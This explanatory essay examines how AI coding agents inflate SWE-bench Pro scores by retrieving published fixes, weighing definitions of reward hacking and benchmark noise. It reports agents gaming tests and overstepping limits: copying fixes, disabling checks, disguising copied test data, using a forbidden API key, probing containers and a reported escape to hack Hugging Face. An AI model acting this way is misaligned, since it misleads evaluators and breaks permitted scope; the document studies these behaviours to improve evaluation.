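The Better Stack story also included a figure about memorisation. In AInauten News's summary, Qwen 2.5's score on SST-2, the film review test, falls from 90% to between 30% and 40% after an adjustment for contamination. The summary gives no source. The closest match, and probably the origin, is *DCR* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which reports results for seven sizes of Qwen 2.5. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 94.6% on SST-2 before the adjustment and 30.7% after it, and the three larger versions had similar scores. Nothing confirms that Better Stack used these results.

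If it is the origin, the claim is misleading, because nobody removed the contamination and tested the model again. Xu and colleagues asked each model a series of questions to see whether it knew about the subject of the benchmark, facts about the benchmark, its test questions, or its questions and answers together. They marked each response by hand as showing contamination or not. A set of rules then combined the results into a risk factor between 0 and 1, and they reduced the raw score with the formula

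adjusted accuracy = raw accuracy × (1 − risk factor).

The 7-billion-parameter model had a risk factor of 0.676, and 94.56% × (1 − 0.6759) is 30.65%.

The 30.7% score can't be the model's real ability, because SST-2 has only two possible answers and random guessing would score about 50%. A model that truly scored 30.7% would do better if someone reversed all its answers. The formula pulls scores towards zero, when a model with no ability to classify film reviews should end up near 50%. Xu and colleagues warn that the adjusted score is not the model's accurate performance with all contamination risk removed. Elsewhere, they write as if it showed how poorly Qwen would do on new examples, so a reader could easily believe that it does.

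They did test the method by training models on contaminated text and checking whether the adjustment brought the scores back down. On average, the adjusted scores came within 4 points of the starting values. But for most of the Qwen models the starting value was already an adjusted score, so the agreement is little evidence that the starting value was right. The two small InstructLM models are a better check because they had no measured contamination at the start. After they were trained on the actual SST-2 examples, their adjusted scores were about 12 to 13 points too high.

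Qwen may well have seen SST-2, which has been public since 2013. But a capable language model could also do well on film reviews because it can tell praise from criticism, and the adjustment does not distinguish between these explanations. By contrast, Opus 4.8 actually achieved the 73.0% that Cursor reported.

### A fix that the model half remembers

Retrieval and memorisation can also occur in the same run. One of Gui's tasks was to repair a fault in FFmpeg, a program that converts video and audio. The model GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that the project had already fixed the fault and tried to download the current version of the relevant file from GitHub, but the network was blocked. It tried again to confirm that the connection had failed, then checked the repository for branches or stored references that might contain later commits. When that failed too, it worked out a fix by analysing the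 code.

A case like this can be sorted out by tracing where each piece of information came from. The model knew from training that a fix existed and roughly where to find it. The exact text of the fix would have come from GitHub, so the attempted download counts as an attempt at retrieval. With an open network, an auditor like Cursor's would probably have recorded an upstream lookup, but that label would not have shown that the model searched because it remembered a fix existed.

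The final fix is harder to classify. Gui says the model derived it from the code, and the trajectory supports this. But a model that remembers that a fix exists may also remember some of its contents, which could have helped without leaving any sign in the record. Blocking the network kept the model from looking up the exact text, but not from using whatever it remembered.

Even well-run tests can block retrieval without preventing a model from using a fix it remembers. In Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified runs, the agent has no network access, and Epoch AI removes all git history from after the date of the original issue. This closes the two main routes for retrieval, but OpenAI found models reciting answers to tasks in this benchmark from memory. Opus 4.8 could also have remembered fixes for some of the 534 tasks it solved in Cursor's strict harness, although OpenAI's check suggests that this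 is less common on SWE-bench Pro.

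## When looking up the answer counts as reward hacking

Jain calls copying published fixes reward hacking, but whether that label fits depends on what the test is for. Programmers routinely look things up, and an agent that finds an existing fix for a bug has arguably acted sensibly.

The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and developers reward the attempts that a program marks as successful, making similar behaviour more likely. Gui describes reward hacking as earning a high reward without completing the intended task. The reward captures only part of what the developers want, so training reinforces any behaviour that earns it, including behaviour they would not approve of. Cursor's experiment tested Opus 4.8 without training it, so strictly there was a score and no reward. People now also use the term for tests, when a model gets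 a high score without completing the intended task.

A run can meet one half of that definition without the other. An agent that searches for a published fix, finds nothing and then repairs the bug itself has tried to take a shortcut, but its score is still valid. Another agent may read about how a library works and score higher as a result, without defeating the test's purpose.

### Tool use, broken rules and deception

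The command an agent runs is rarely enough to show whether it is reward hacking. According to *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, a guide from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards institute NIST, agents in CAISI's tests used the internet mostly to install software packages, but the same download tools can fetch a merged fix. In one of Gui's tasks, agents have to repair a build script that fails to link a library, and they list the installed packages. Gui treats that listing as a search for leaked answers in other tasks, but as ordinary engineering in this one, because anyone repairing the script would need the information.

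Reward hacking doesn't have to break a rule either. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one powerful graphics processor to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. The rules prohibited changes to the scoring script and to its templates, the fixed formats in which it presents each question. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro trained its model on a different format from the one the script would use. It got round the rule without editing the protected files, by changing a setting in the trained model so that the script would treat it as another type of model and apply a different template.

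It also described the trick in its final message to the user, so it deceived nobody. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly failed to train a working model and handed in a ready-made one. The rules did forbid this, but it admitted what it had done in a code comment. Opus 4.6 looks worse because in one run it put test problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names but changed nothing else. Rank and colleagues read this as an attempt to obscure the copying.

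A model's failure to report cheating is weaker evidence of deception. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not reliably report cheating when it asked them. A model may stay silent to hide a shortcut or because it doesn't classify the shortcut as cheating. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the Oxford researcher Harry Mayne says that "scheming requires intent". Deception also requires intent, which a copied fix in a trajectory doesn't establish.

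### The argument and three objections

The case for calling retrieval reward hacking runs as follows:

1. SWE-bench Pro exists to measure whether an agent can write a fix.
2. An agent that copies the merged fix passes without writing one.
3. The agent therefore earns its score without showing the ability that the test exists to measure.

One objection to calling this reward hacking is that the prompt may never forbid searching. An agent told only to fix a bug could reasonably conclude that any working fix is acceptable. CAISI admits that it ran agents on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, without telling them not to look up the solutions, although many of the puzzles have published walkthroughs.

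That is a good defence of the agent, but it doesn't change what SWE-bench Pro's builders want to measure. They take care not to reveal the developers' solution, and that care would be pointless if copying the solution counted as success.

The purpose of a test isn't always so clear, though. While searching its logs, CAISI realised that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly state the preferred setting, so CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts the others had posted. Evaluators who differ over what an agent may use can also differ over whether looking up an answer defeats the test's purpose.

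Another objection is that an agent shows a useful skill when it finds and applies the merged fix. Engineers check whether someone has already fixed a bug, since rewriting an existing fix would waste their time. People who maintain old releases of a program also regularly copy fixes from newer ones, which is called backporting.

Searching the web is realistic, but it is unrealistically likely to turn up the answer on SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark recreates the moment before a fix existed, yet every public task now has a published answer, which a new bug usually doesn't. Tutanota's developers had no merged change to find when they repaired their error handling. CAISI makes this point about SWE-bench Verified, noting that an agent repairing software in the real world can't look ahead to see how somebody else solved exactly the same problem.

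The remaining objection is that whoever left the answer within reach is at fault. *To Train or To Game*, a commentary on PostTrainBench, argues that the easiest way to improve a score on that benchmark is often illegitimate, and that the reward hacking directly reflected this design. The commentary also argues that, for the agent, there is no meaningful difference between improving the model and gaming the evaluation, only a higher or lower score.

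This may well be right about blame. Builders who leave later commits in a container have made the mistake, and it would be odd to direct all the criticism at the model. But the score is still flawed, whoever is to blame. Jain accepts this about Cursor's own model, whose result in the standard harness was "real in the narrow sense that the harness produced it" but mixed coding ability with access to known fixes.

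The argument applies only to tests with the purpose assumed in its first step. Jain concedes that open access is right for some others. If a team wants to know how well an agent uses everything around a real codebase, the web and the history can be part of the task. A test of backporting has to include the newer version. Jain writes that "the problem is when that access changes what the score means," so whether a lookup counts as reward hacking depends on what the test is meant to measure.

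### Where existing definitions draw the line

NIST's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a search that CAISI made through its old test logs. It counts a solution as cheating if it goes against the evaluators' intent, even if the solution breaks no rule in the prompt and regardless of whether the model understood, or should have understood, what the evaluators expected. NIST gives two reasons why intent matters for the validity of a measurement. The result may not carry over to situations outside the test, and models that respect the intent of their instructions end up at a disadvantage against models that don't.

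CAISI divides cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent uses information that the evaluators did not intend it to have and it would not have in the real situation. In one run on SWE-bench Verified, for example, OpenAI's o3 downloaded the developers' solution from GitHub. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scoring program without solving the task. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made an internal check fail when certain keys and values overlapped. The suggested fix in the bug report was to remove the duplicates, but o4-mini switched off the check instead.

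The division usefully separates retrieval from reward hacking that leaves software broken. Copying a merged fix removes the bug, but CAISI still counts it as cheating because the evaluators wanted to learn whether the agent could fix the bug without that help.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper on how to reward coding agents during training, treats reward hacking as a special case of a false positive, meaning an incorrect solution that passes the tests. That fits o4-mini's disabled check but not a merged fix, which is correct by the developers' own standard. The paper handles such cases by extending the idea from the code to the agent's behaviour, so a run can count as a false positive if the final patch works but the agent did not reach it through legitimate software engineering. Applying this test requires someone to examine the whole trajectory.

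The Qwen Team had an automated reviewer do so for an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, on its training tasks. The model solved 59.99% of them overall. The paper lists seven behaviours through which an agent might pass without doing the intended work:

| Behaviour | Source of the opportunity | Share of runs | Solved in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the repository's history | Environment | 21.11% | 56.55% |
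| Tampering with the tests | Environment | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the evaluation harness | Environment | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | Environment | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Writing the patch with the evaluator in mind | Environment | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Retrieving solution files | Agent's own search | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | Agent's own search | 7.03% | 61.69% |

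The Qwen Team had already removed later commits and disabled the network for tasks that didn't need it, which probably explains why searching the commit history brought no advantage. Runs in which agents retrieved solution files succeeded much more often, but the correlation across all runs was weak, at 0.054 where 1 would be perfect. The success rates for the other shortcuts are also hard to interpret, because agents may use some of them mainly when a task is going badly, which would lower the success rate even if the shortcut helped.

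These behaviours can lead to reward hacking, but developers also search a project's history for many good reasons, so the 21% does not measure the share of runs that cheated. The table's division by source is more useful for the dispute about blame. Builders can remove a leak from the environment in advance, but whether an agent looks elsewhere depends partly on the model's behaviour.

Gui starts from what an engineer could legitimately use: the code at the base commit, the task and the history that led up to it. Reward hacking begins when the agent reaches for later information, or for information that contains the answer. Gui then grades it by how far the agent departs from normal work:

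- Low severity covers later commits and branches that the agent reads through ordinary git commands while looking for the fix, and attempts to download the fix from the project's website.
- High severity covers reading git's raw storage to recover commits that no branch or tag leads to any more.
- Critical severity covers searches outside the repository, through installed packages, caches and the rest of the disk, for newer code or hidden tests. It also includes probing the limits of the container.

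This severity scale has little to do with the effect on a score. Downloading the developers' fix, the most common method in Cursor's audit, is rated low even though it is enough to pass, while searching the disk and finding nothing is rated critical. The ratings make more sense as a measure of danger because, as Gui points out, the same search on a programmer's own computer would reach private files, other projects and login credentials.

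Gui treats routine browsing of the history as honest work, even when the agent runs a command that lists every branch and shows later commits, because the agent was not looking for those commits. This requires a judgement about the agent's purpose, which NIST's approach avoids. Gui's exemption is reasonable for judging the agent's conduct but too generous for judging its score, because an agent that stumbles on the fix and uses it gets a score as misleading as if it had searched for the fix.

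The other is recall. Gui does not count it against a model when it reproduces a fix that it saw in training, because the model had the knowledge before the run began. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) instead lists training memory as a shortcut, alongside git history and upstream code. Recall can inflate a score, because it won't help with a bug that nobody has solved. But recalling a fix involves no step that the model could have skipped. AISI's definition of cheating, reproduced in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026), requires an action that is out of scope or against the rules, and recall does not obviously qualify. It seems clearer to call recall contamination and keep "reward hacking" for what the agent does during the run.

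### From reading documentation to using leaked tests

CAISI lists consulting documentation among the legitimate uses of the internet that it saw in cybersecurity tests, and none of these definitions rules out reading documentation for the version under repair. Documentation for a later version is more questionable, because release notes can reveal what the developers changed. In the Django task with the `edit_only` parameter, for example, the later release's documentation could include the name that the hidden tests require. Project websites often show their newest documentation first, so an agent could come across part of the answer without looking for it.

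Deliberately copying a merged fix is cheating by all of these standards. CAISI would call it solution contamination, *The Verification Horizon* has a category for looking up fixes, and Gui would rate its severity low or high depending on where the agent found the fix. Reading the fix and then writing its own version, as o3 might have done after its "lesson", is nearly the same, because the agent has still used information that the test was supposed to withhold.

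One agent in Cursor's audit copied the expected error text from leaked tests into its code. If the code only satisfies the test, this combines both of CAISI's kinds of cheating. It is also worse for users than a copied fix, because the program could fail on a slightly different input.

Even here, if the rest of the agent's fix worked, the agent may have used the leaked tests only to get past an unfair requirement. Some hidden tests require exact wording that the instructions never provide, as in the OpenLibrary task with the extra space. Using the leaked tests this way would still be solution contamination, but the repaired program could be good. Jain's short description of the case doesn't give enough detail to tell whether this happened.

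Agents can also go far beyond the test environment to find answers. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Training on other models' answers

PostTrainBench provides a harder case. Suppose Opus 4.8 came top by training its small model on the outputs of stronger models, a method called distillation. Much of the small model's skill would then come from those models, which can look like copying on a large scale. The paper came out in March 2026, before Opus 4.8, and the best agent in it is Opus 4.6, with an average score of 23.2%. But its rules are detailed enough to decide whether distillation would count as reward hacking.

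Rank and colleagues let agents freely choose their data sources and training methods and give them unrestricted internet access. Agents may not train on the benchmark's test data, change the scoring script or start from any model except the one they receive. The official versions of the small models, which their developers trained with far more computing power, average 51.1%. Rank and colleagues expect that getting close to this score will probably require distillation from more capable models, reinforcement learning or even new methods.

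Distillation is therefore an expected way to do well. The benchmark measures how well an agent can train a model with whatever it can find, including a good teacher model, so getting the top score this way would not in itself be reward hacking. In SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, finding the developers' solution replaces the work the benchmark is meant to measure.

The verdict changes if the agent gets the outputs in a forbidden way. In some PostTrainBench tasks, the scoring script needs a key to OpenAI's paid service, and the instructions allow agents to use the key only for scoring. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to use the service to produce training data. Around the seventh hour, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the limited text available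 to the model. If they are right, the run is poor evidence of deceit, because the agent no longer had access to the explicit rule it broke.

The contents of the training data also matter. Opus 4.6 trained the small model on a public dataset that included problems derived from HumanEval, the coding test it was trying to improve the model's score on. Rank and colleagues count this as indirect contamination, which they consider as much of a problem as copying the test directly, but harder to detect.

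Some of the contamination may have been accidental. The BFCL benchmark tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, and its public dataset has a part labelled "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used that part to train three of the four small models, often without recognising the problem. Rank and colleagues call this reward hacking too, because they define the term broadly as raising the score by any means other than actually improving the model. Trusting the label was an understandable mistake, but the resulting score is no more valid than if the agent had copied the questions on purpose.

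### Why the label matters

The claim that Opus 4.8's score overstates how well it writes fixes needs different evidence from the claim that Opus 4.8 cheats. To support the claim about the score, Cursor has to show that the agent used published fixes and did worse without access to them. The audit and the rerun both address this. Cursor doesn't have to show what the model's motives were or whether it understood the rules.

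A claim about the model's character would require knowing much more, including what the prompt said, whether the model recognised that the evaluators would object, and whether it would do something similar outside a test. NIST treats a model's willingness to go against the spirit of its instructions as a separate question that matters for real-world use. Without the wording of Cursor's prompts, Jain's post is weak evidence on that question.

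The claim about the score is enough for a company choosing a model to repair its private code. A company that plans to give an agent access to its own systems also needs to know how the agent behaves when it meets a restriction, which can't be learned by counting copied fixes from an open test environment.

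## What a fall of 14 points does and does not measure

In Cursor's harness, with Cursor's prompt, Opus 4.8 scored 14.1 points higher on coding with access to the web and the project's history than without either. Many readers will conclude that published answers inflated the model's score by 14 points, and in that narrow sense they are right.

The evidence is uneven for four further conclusions that people usually draw, and it points against some of them. These are that the model could not have written the fixes it copied, that the restrictions removed only those fixes, that Anthropic's advertised score is too high by the same amount, and that 73.0% is the model's true ability.

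### Copied fixes that the model could also write

According to Jain, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its passes, but that doesn't mean it was unable to solve those tasks itself. If Cursor had marked all those passes as failures, the model would have scored 32.3% (236 of 731 tasks), compared with the 73.0% it scored in the strict harness. Some evaluators do fail runs on similar grounds. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) forbids two git commands that display a project's history. Where an agent's settings can't fully disable them, the testers search the trajectory afterwards and fail any successful run that contains either command. That may be a fair penalty for breaking a rule, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the task without them.

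Jain gives totals for the two harnesses but not the result for each task, so only a range can be calculated for how many of the copied fixes the model could also write. In the standard harness, the tasks divide as follows:

| Result in the standard harness | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed after retrieving the fix | 401 |
| Passed without retrieving the fix | 236 |
| Failed | 94 |

The model passed 534 tasks in the strict harness. Let *r* be the number of these that come from the 401 tasks with a retrieved fix, *a* the number from the 236 other passes, and *b* the number from the 94 failures. Then

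*r* = 534 − *a* − *b*.

The value of *a* is at most 236. If no earlier failure became a pass, *b* is zero and *r* is at least 298, or 74% of the 401. If all 94 did, *b* is 94 and *r* is at least 204, or 51%. So even in the least favourable case, the model solved more than half of the tasks on which it had retrieved the answer.

The 51% figure would require the model, without the published answers, to solve every task it had failed with access to them and to repeat all 236 of its other passes. Some earlier failures probably did become passes, because agents don't give the same result every time, but surely not all of them.

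*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development tasks, gives an idea of how often results change by chance. It compares two sets of runs by the same model, one of which includes a simulated user who responds when the first attempt fails. The first attempts have identical conditions in both sets, so they should differ only by chance. Their results changed between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks, or 11.5%. For a second model the rate was 12.7%.

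If two runs differ only by chance, about as many tasks should go from pass to fail as from fail to pass. Dan and colleagues ran the model GLM-5.3 on their revised SWE-bench Pro tasks in two harnesses, Pi and OpenCode. It solved 12 tasks only in Pi and 11 only in OpenCode, about what chance would produce if the harness made no difference.

SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate revision by Zheng and colleagues, blocks code hosts such as GitHub and hides leftover test files. According to Dan and colleagues, 186 of one model's passes became failures once the leaks were blocked, while only 15 failures became passes. Chance can't plausibly explain that imbalance. If the comparison covered all 731 tasks, the net loss of 171 would be a fall of 23.4 points, well above Cursor's 14.1. Dan and colleagues don't name the model or say how many of its passes involved copying, so we can't tell from the 186 what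 share of the copied fixes the model couldn't have written itself.

These rates allow a rough estimate for Cursor's experiment. If chance moved 15 tasks in each direction, with the losses spread evenly over the earlier passes, about 6 of the losses would fall among the 236 tasks passed without retrieval, leaving 230. Then *r* would be 534 − 230 − 15 = 289, or 72% of the 401. At *WatchPoint*'s rate of 11.5%, about 42 tasks would move in each direction, and *r* would be 272, or 68%. Both estimates use inputs from other models and setups, but they suggest that Opus 4.8 could write roughly seven in ten of the fixes it had retrieved.

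In a direct count on the same benchmark, Dan and colleagues also found 351 tasks that an unnamed frontier model solved after copying the reference fix word for word from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of them, or 68%. That is very close to the estimate for Opus 4.8, though the match may be partly luck. The model probably failed some of the other 114 by chance on its second attempt, which would make 68% too low, but 68% would be too high if the model could still find some fixes elsewhere.

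The model may still have retrieved some fixes in the strict harness, in addition to any it remembered from training. Jain calls the network restriction a "best-effort control", and package registries stayed open. A registry can carry a later release of the project the agent is repairing, and that release may include the fix.

How often a model copies answers is different from how much copying raises its score, because copying adds a point only on a task the model would otherwise have failed. If a model could solve every task but copied every answer out of convenience, its score would not fall when testers closed the network. Cursor's 63% is the share of Opus 4.8's successful runs in which it copied the answer. Without internet access, the model passed a net 103 fewer tasks, or 16% of its 637 passes with access, which is a better guide to how often copying turned a failure into a pass.

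### What else the restrictions removed

An agent with an open network can look up the merged fix, but it can also read a library's manual, search for an error message or follow a link in the bug report. Cursor's strict harness blocked all of this because it allowed only downloads from package registries. So some of the 14.1-point fall may come from losing ordinary help rather than access to the fix.

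*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* acknowledges that some task descriptions link to issues or images, so an agent without web access may miss part of the problem. The testers disable web access anyway because they consider leaked answers the bigger risk. Missing information is probably less of an issue on SWE-bench Pro, where human writers added requirements to each task, than on benchmarks that give the agent only the original bug report.

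Cursor also removed more of the project's history than this purpose required. It replaced the whole history with a single commit, so the agent lost the earlier commits along with the later ones. Developers use earlier commits to find out when a bug appeared or why somebody wrote a line a certain way, and that information was available before the fix existed. SWE-bench's own repair removes only the later commits.

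*BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark with tasks that often need knowledge from outside the repository, points out that it is hard to isolate what access to outside information contributes in coding products such as Claude Code and Codex, because they combine web search with their own prompts, tool rules and models. Cursor avoided much of this problem by comparing the same model with and without access. But it removed several kinds of information at once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the published fix from that of the documentation.

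Other results suggest that losing access to documentation explains only a small part of the fall. SWE-Bench Pro Verified blocks a list of websites rather than the whole network, yet far more passes were lost than gained. This control is imperfect because many projects also keep their documentation on GitHub. Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point under Cursor's restrictions, but they would have had little effect if it seldom used the web.

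The best evidence that strong models don't need online documentation for these tasks comes from the revised benchmark by Dan and colleagues. Their agents could reach nothing on the network except the model itself, yet each of the 642 tasks was solved by at least one frontier system. The newer Claude Opus 5 solved all but four. To allow for the missing network, engineers did have to add a fact about the environment, such as the absence of a network or the exact version of a library, to five sets of instructions. The network also had to be open again during grading because 32 tasks download software while their tests run. Cursor's exception for package registries should have covered most needs of that kind.

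### How far a single run can be trusted

The margin of error on Cursor's result, about 4 points, comes from a standard formula, but researchers have also run agents repeatedly to measure how much the scores vary.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each model was run with two harnesses and two temperature settings, for twelve configurations in total. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. Each configuration was run ten times, and the gap between its best and worst runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 points, depending on the configuration.

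Runs still varied with the temperature set to 0, which should in theory make the model give the same output every time. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change a token, which can lead the agent to read a different file or try a different command. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and reached quite different solutions.

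Results vary much more for individual tasks than for the total score. Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, averaged 63.5% in one configuration, and its ten scores all lay between 61.8% and 65.0%. But with five attempts at each task, it would solve 76.2% of the tasks at least once and only 49.1% every time, so the result depended on the run for roughly a quarter of the tasks. If a model passes a single task in the standard harness and fails it in the strict one, that is weak evidence that the model needed the published fix.

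The total is more reliable. The noisiest configuration had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Cursor's fall is more than five times that. Opus 4.8 may be noisier or steadier than these older models, but it would have to be several times noisier for chance to produce a fall this large.

*EvoWeb* (2026) gives one measurement of how much Opus 4.8's own results vary between runs, though on a different kind of test, in which agents make ten successive changes to each of 32 web applications. Over three full runs, Opus 4.8's grade had a standard deviation of about 0.025, or 2.5 points if the grade runs from 0 to 1. The variation on SWE-bench Pro is probably smaller, because its 731 tasks should make it less noisy than a benchmark with only 32 applications.

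Cursor's own results also show signs of noise. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.7 lost 3.3 points at low effort, 1.6 at medium and 3.7 at high. The smaller loss at medium effort may have a real cause, but random variation would be enough to explain it. A second pair of runs with Opus 4.8 could easily have given a fall of 12 or 16 points on SWE-bench Pro.

### Anthropic's score was already lower

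Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the document on tests and risks published with the model, describes the 69.2% that Anthropic advertises for SWE-bench Pro as the average of five trials at maximum effort. Even Cursor's strict score is higher than that, so the 14.1-point fall is not a correction to Anthropic's figure.

The card shows that Anthropic, like Cursor, ran the model at maximum effort, so the effort setting can't explain why Cursor's standard score was 18 points higher. Anthropic says the score peaks at the setting just below maximum and is about the same at maximum.

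The remaining explanations are the harness and the amount of retrieval. Dan and colleagues tested three models, each in three harnesses, with retrieval blocked. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. A difference of that size could easily explain why Cursor's strict score is 3.8 points above Anthropic's figure. The 18-point gap seems too large to explain the same way, so Anthropic's runs probably involved much less retrieval than Cursor's standard ones.

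The scores on SWE-bench Multilingual support this. Anthropic's figures for three models can be compared with the ones that Jain reports at maximum effort:

| Model | Anthropic | Cursor, standard harness | Cursor, strict harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 76.33% | 76.06% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80.5% | 84.80% | 80.47% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.4% | 91.16% | 82.03% |

Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.7 is almost identical to Cursor's strict score. For Opus 4.8, it is 2.4 points above the strict score and 6.8 points below the standard one. The harnesses differ, so a close match could be a coincidence, but one would expect this pattern if Anthropic's agents had little or no access to published fixes.

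Anthropic does not confirm that, however. The card's section on SWE-bench gives no rule for network access or git history. The card does say that agents have no internet access on ProgramBench, a test in which they rebuild a program from its compiled form, and its appendices list the websites blocked during two web research tests. For SWE-bench Pro, it says only that the problems have "no public ground-truth leakage" (ground truth means the correct answer). Taken literally, this is wrong, because the developers' fix for every public task is online. In the July card for Opus 5, Anthropic changed the phrase to "reduced public ground-truth leakage" and still listed Opus 4.8 at 69.2%.

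The Opus 4.8 card refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for its check on memorisation. That card describes an AI auditor that compares each patch with the reference fix and estimates the probability of memorisation. Signs of memorisation include identical code where other approaches were possible, and comments with the same distinctive wording. A simpler program also looks for copied comments. If any attempt by any of the compared models was flagged, Anthropic excluded that task and recalculated the scores. At the main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

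Anthropic designed this check to find fixes remembered from training. But it examines only the finished patch, not how the agent got it, so it should often flag fixes copied from GitHub too. If Anthropic's models had copied fixes from the web in 57% of their runs, as Opus 4.8 did in Cursor's audit, the check would probably have flagged far more than 15% of the tasks. This evidence is indirect and concerns earlier models, and the auditor had instructions to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Still, the result fits the other signs that retrieval contributed little to the 69.2%.

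### Broken tasks in the original benchmark

If a benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, even a model that never looks anything up will score below its real ability. Two large reviews found many SWE-bench Pro tasks with such tests.

OpenAI published the first of them in July 2026. It ran an automated filter over the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks, which flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the code then investigated these tasks more closely, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

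OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. Some tests require code details that the instructions don't mention. Some instructions omit whole requirements that the tests enforce, and others mislead the agent or contradict the tests. Finally, some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

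OpenAI's models trailed Anthropic's on SWE-bench Pro, so OpenAI had a reason to welcome its retirement. But the company that built the benchmark went on to find even more to repair. Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, reviewed all 731 tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the problems that the automated audits had flagged. The team repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89, so it changed or removed 480, about two thirds of the benchmark:

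| Main fault | Repaired | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading software or container | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

For 223 of the 228 repairs in the grading row, the task-specific changes affected only grading files, for example so that a script ran only the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. The "other" row includes 15 sets of instructions that the team reworded without fixing any fault. It would therefore be wrong to say that two thirds of the original tasks were unfair. The faults in the first two rows are the most relevant to a comparison between open and closed access, because they could make a correct solution fail for lack of information that the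 published fix contains. Together they cover 156 tasks, or 21% of the original 731.

To avoid making the tests more lenient, the team also did not rewrite them to match the instructions. If the instructions were at fault, an engineer added the missing behaviour to them without describing how the developers had programmed it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then wrote a solution from the new text. The repair went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

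Models score much higher on the repaired tasks. Dan and colleagues report 99.4% for Opus 5 with retrieval blocked, while Anthropic reports 79.2% on the original benchmark. Dropping 89 tasks explains only part of the difference. A score of 79.2% is about 579 of 731 tasks. Even if Opus 5 had failed all 89 dropped tasks, 579 passes out of the remaining 642 would be 90.2%. At least 9 points must therefore come from the repairs or from differences in the setup. For example, Dan and colleagues ran Opus 5 in Claude Code, at the effort setting just below maximum.

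The individual repairs suggest that faults in the original tasks caused many of the failures. In a task from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, a correct solution had to edit a configuration file that the hidden tests also replaced. The old grading program couldn't apply the tests over the agent's edit, so it recorded a failure. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs to this kind of fault on the original benchmark and none after the repair. Dan and colleagues also examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every configuration they ran on the original version had failed 18 of these tasks, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

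### When copying was the only realistic way to pass

One of the repaired tasks comes from Vuls, a program that scans computers for known security weaknesses. The agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac, and a hidden test includes an application at the path Sample.app whose name the program can't read. The original instructions said to preserve names exactly and remove only surrounding spaces, so some agents reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample" because the developers' code removes the ".app" ending, a rule the instructions didn't mention. Dan and colleagues found that no configuration solved the original task, but all five systems solved it once the instructions included the rule.

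In a case like the OpenLibrary task with the extra space, an agent that follows the instructions would fail, though it could pass by reading the developers' code. Its programming ability is the same either way, and a user who made the same request would probably have been happy with either result.

Some of the 103 tasks Opus 4.8 lost in the strict harness were therefore probably of this kind. On any such tasks, the strict score understates what the model can do, and the fall exaggerates how much its programming depended on published fixes. Cursor ran the original tasks before either review came out, and Jain does not say which tasks the model lost, so an exact count isn't possible.

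If unstated or contradictory requirements were as common among the 103 lost tasks as in the whole benchmark, they would affect about 22 of them, or about 3 of the 14.1 points. The real number could well be higher, because one would expect hidden requirements to be more common in tasks that a model passes when it can see the developers' code and fails when it can't.

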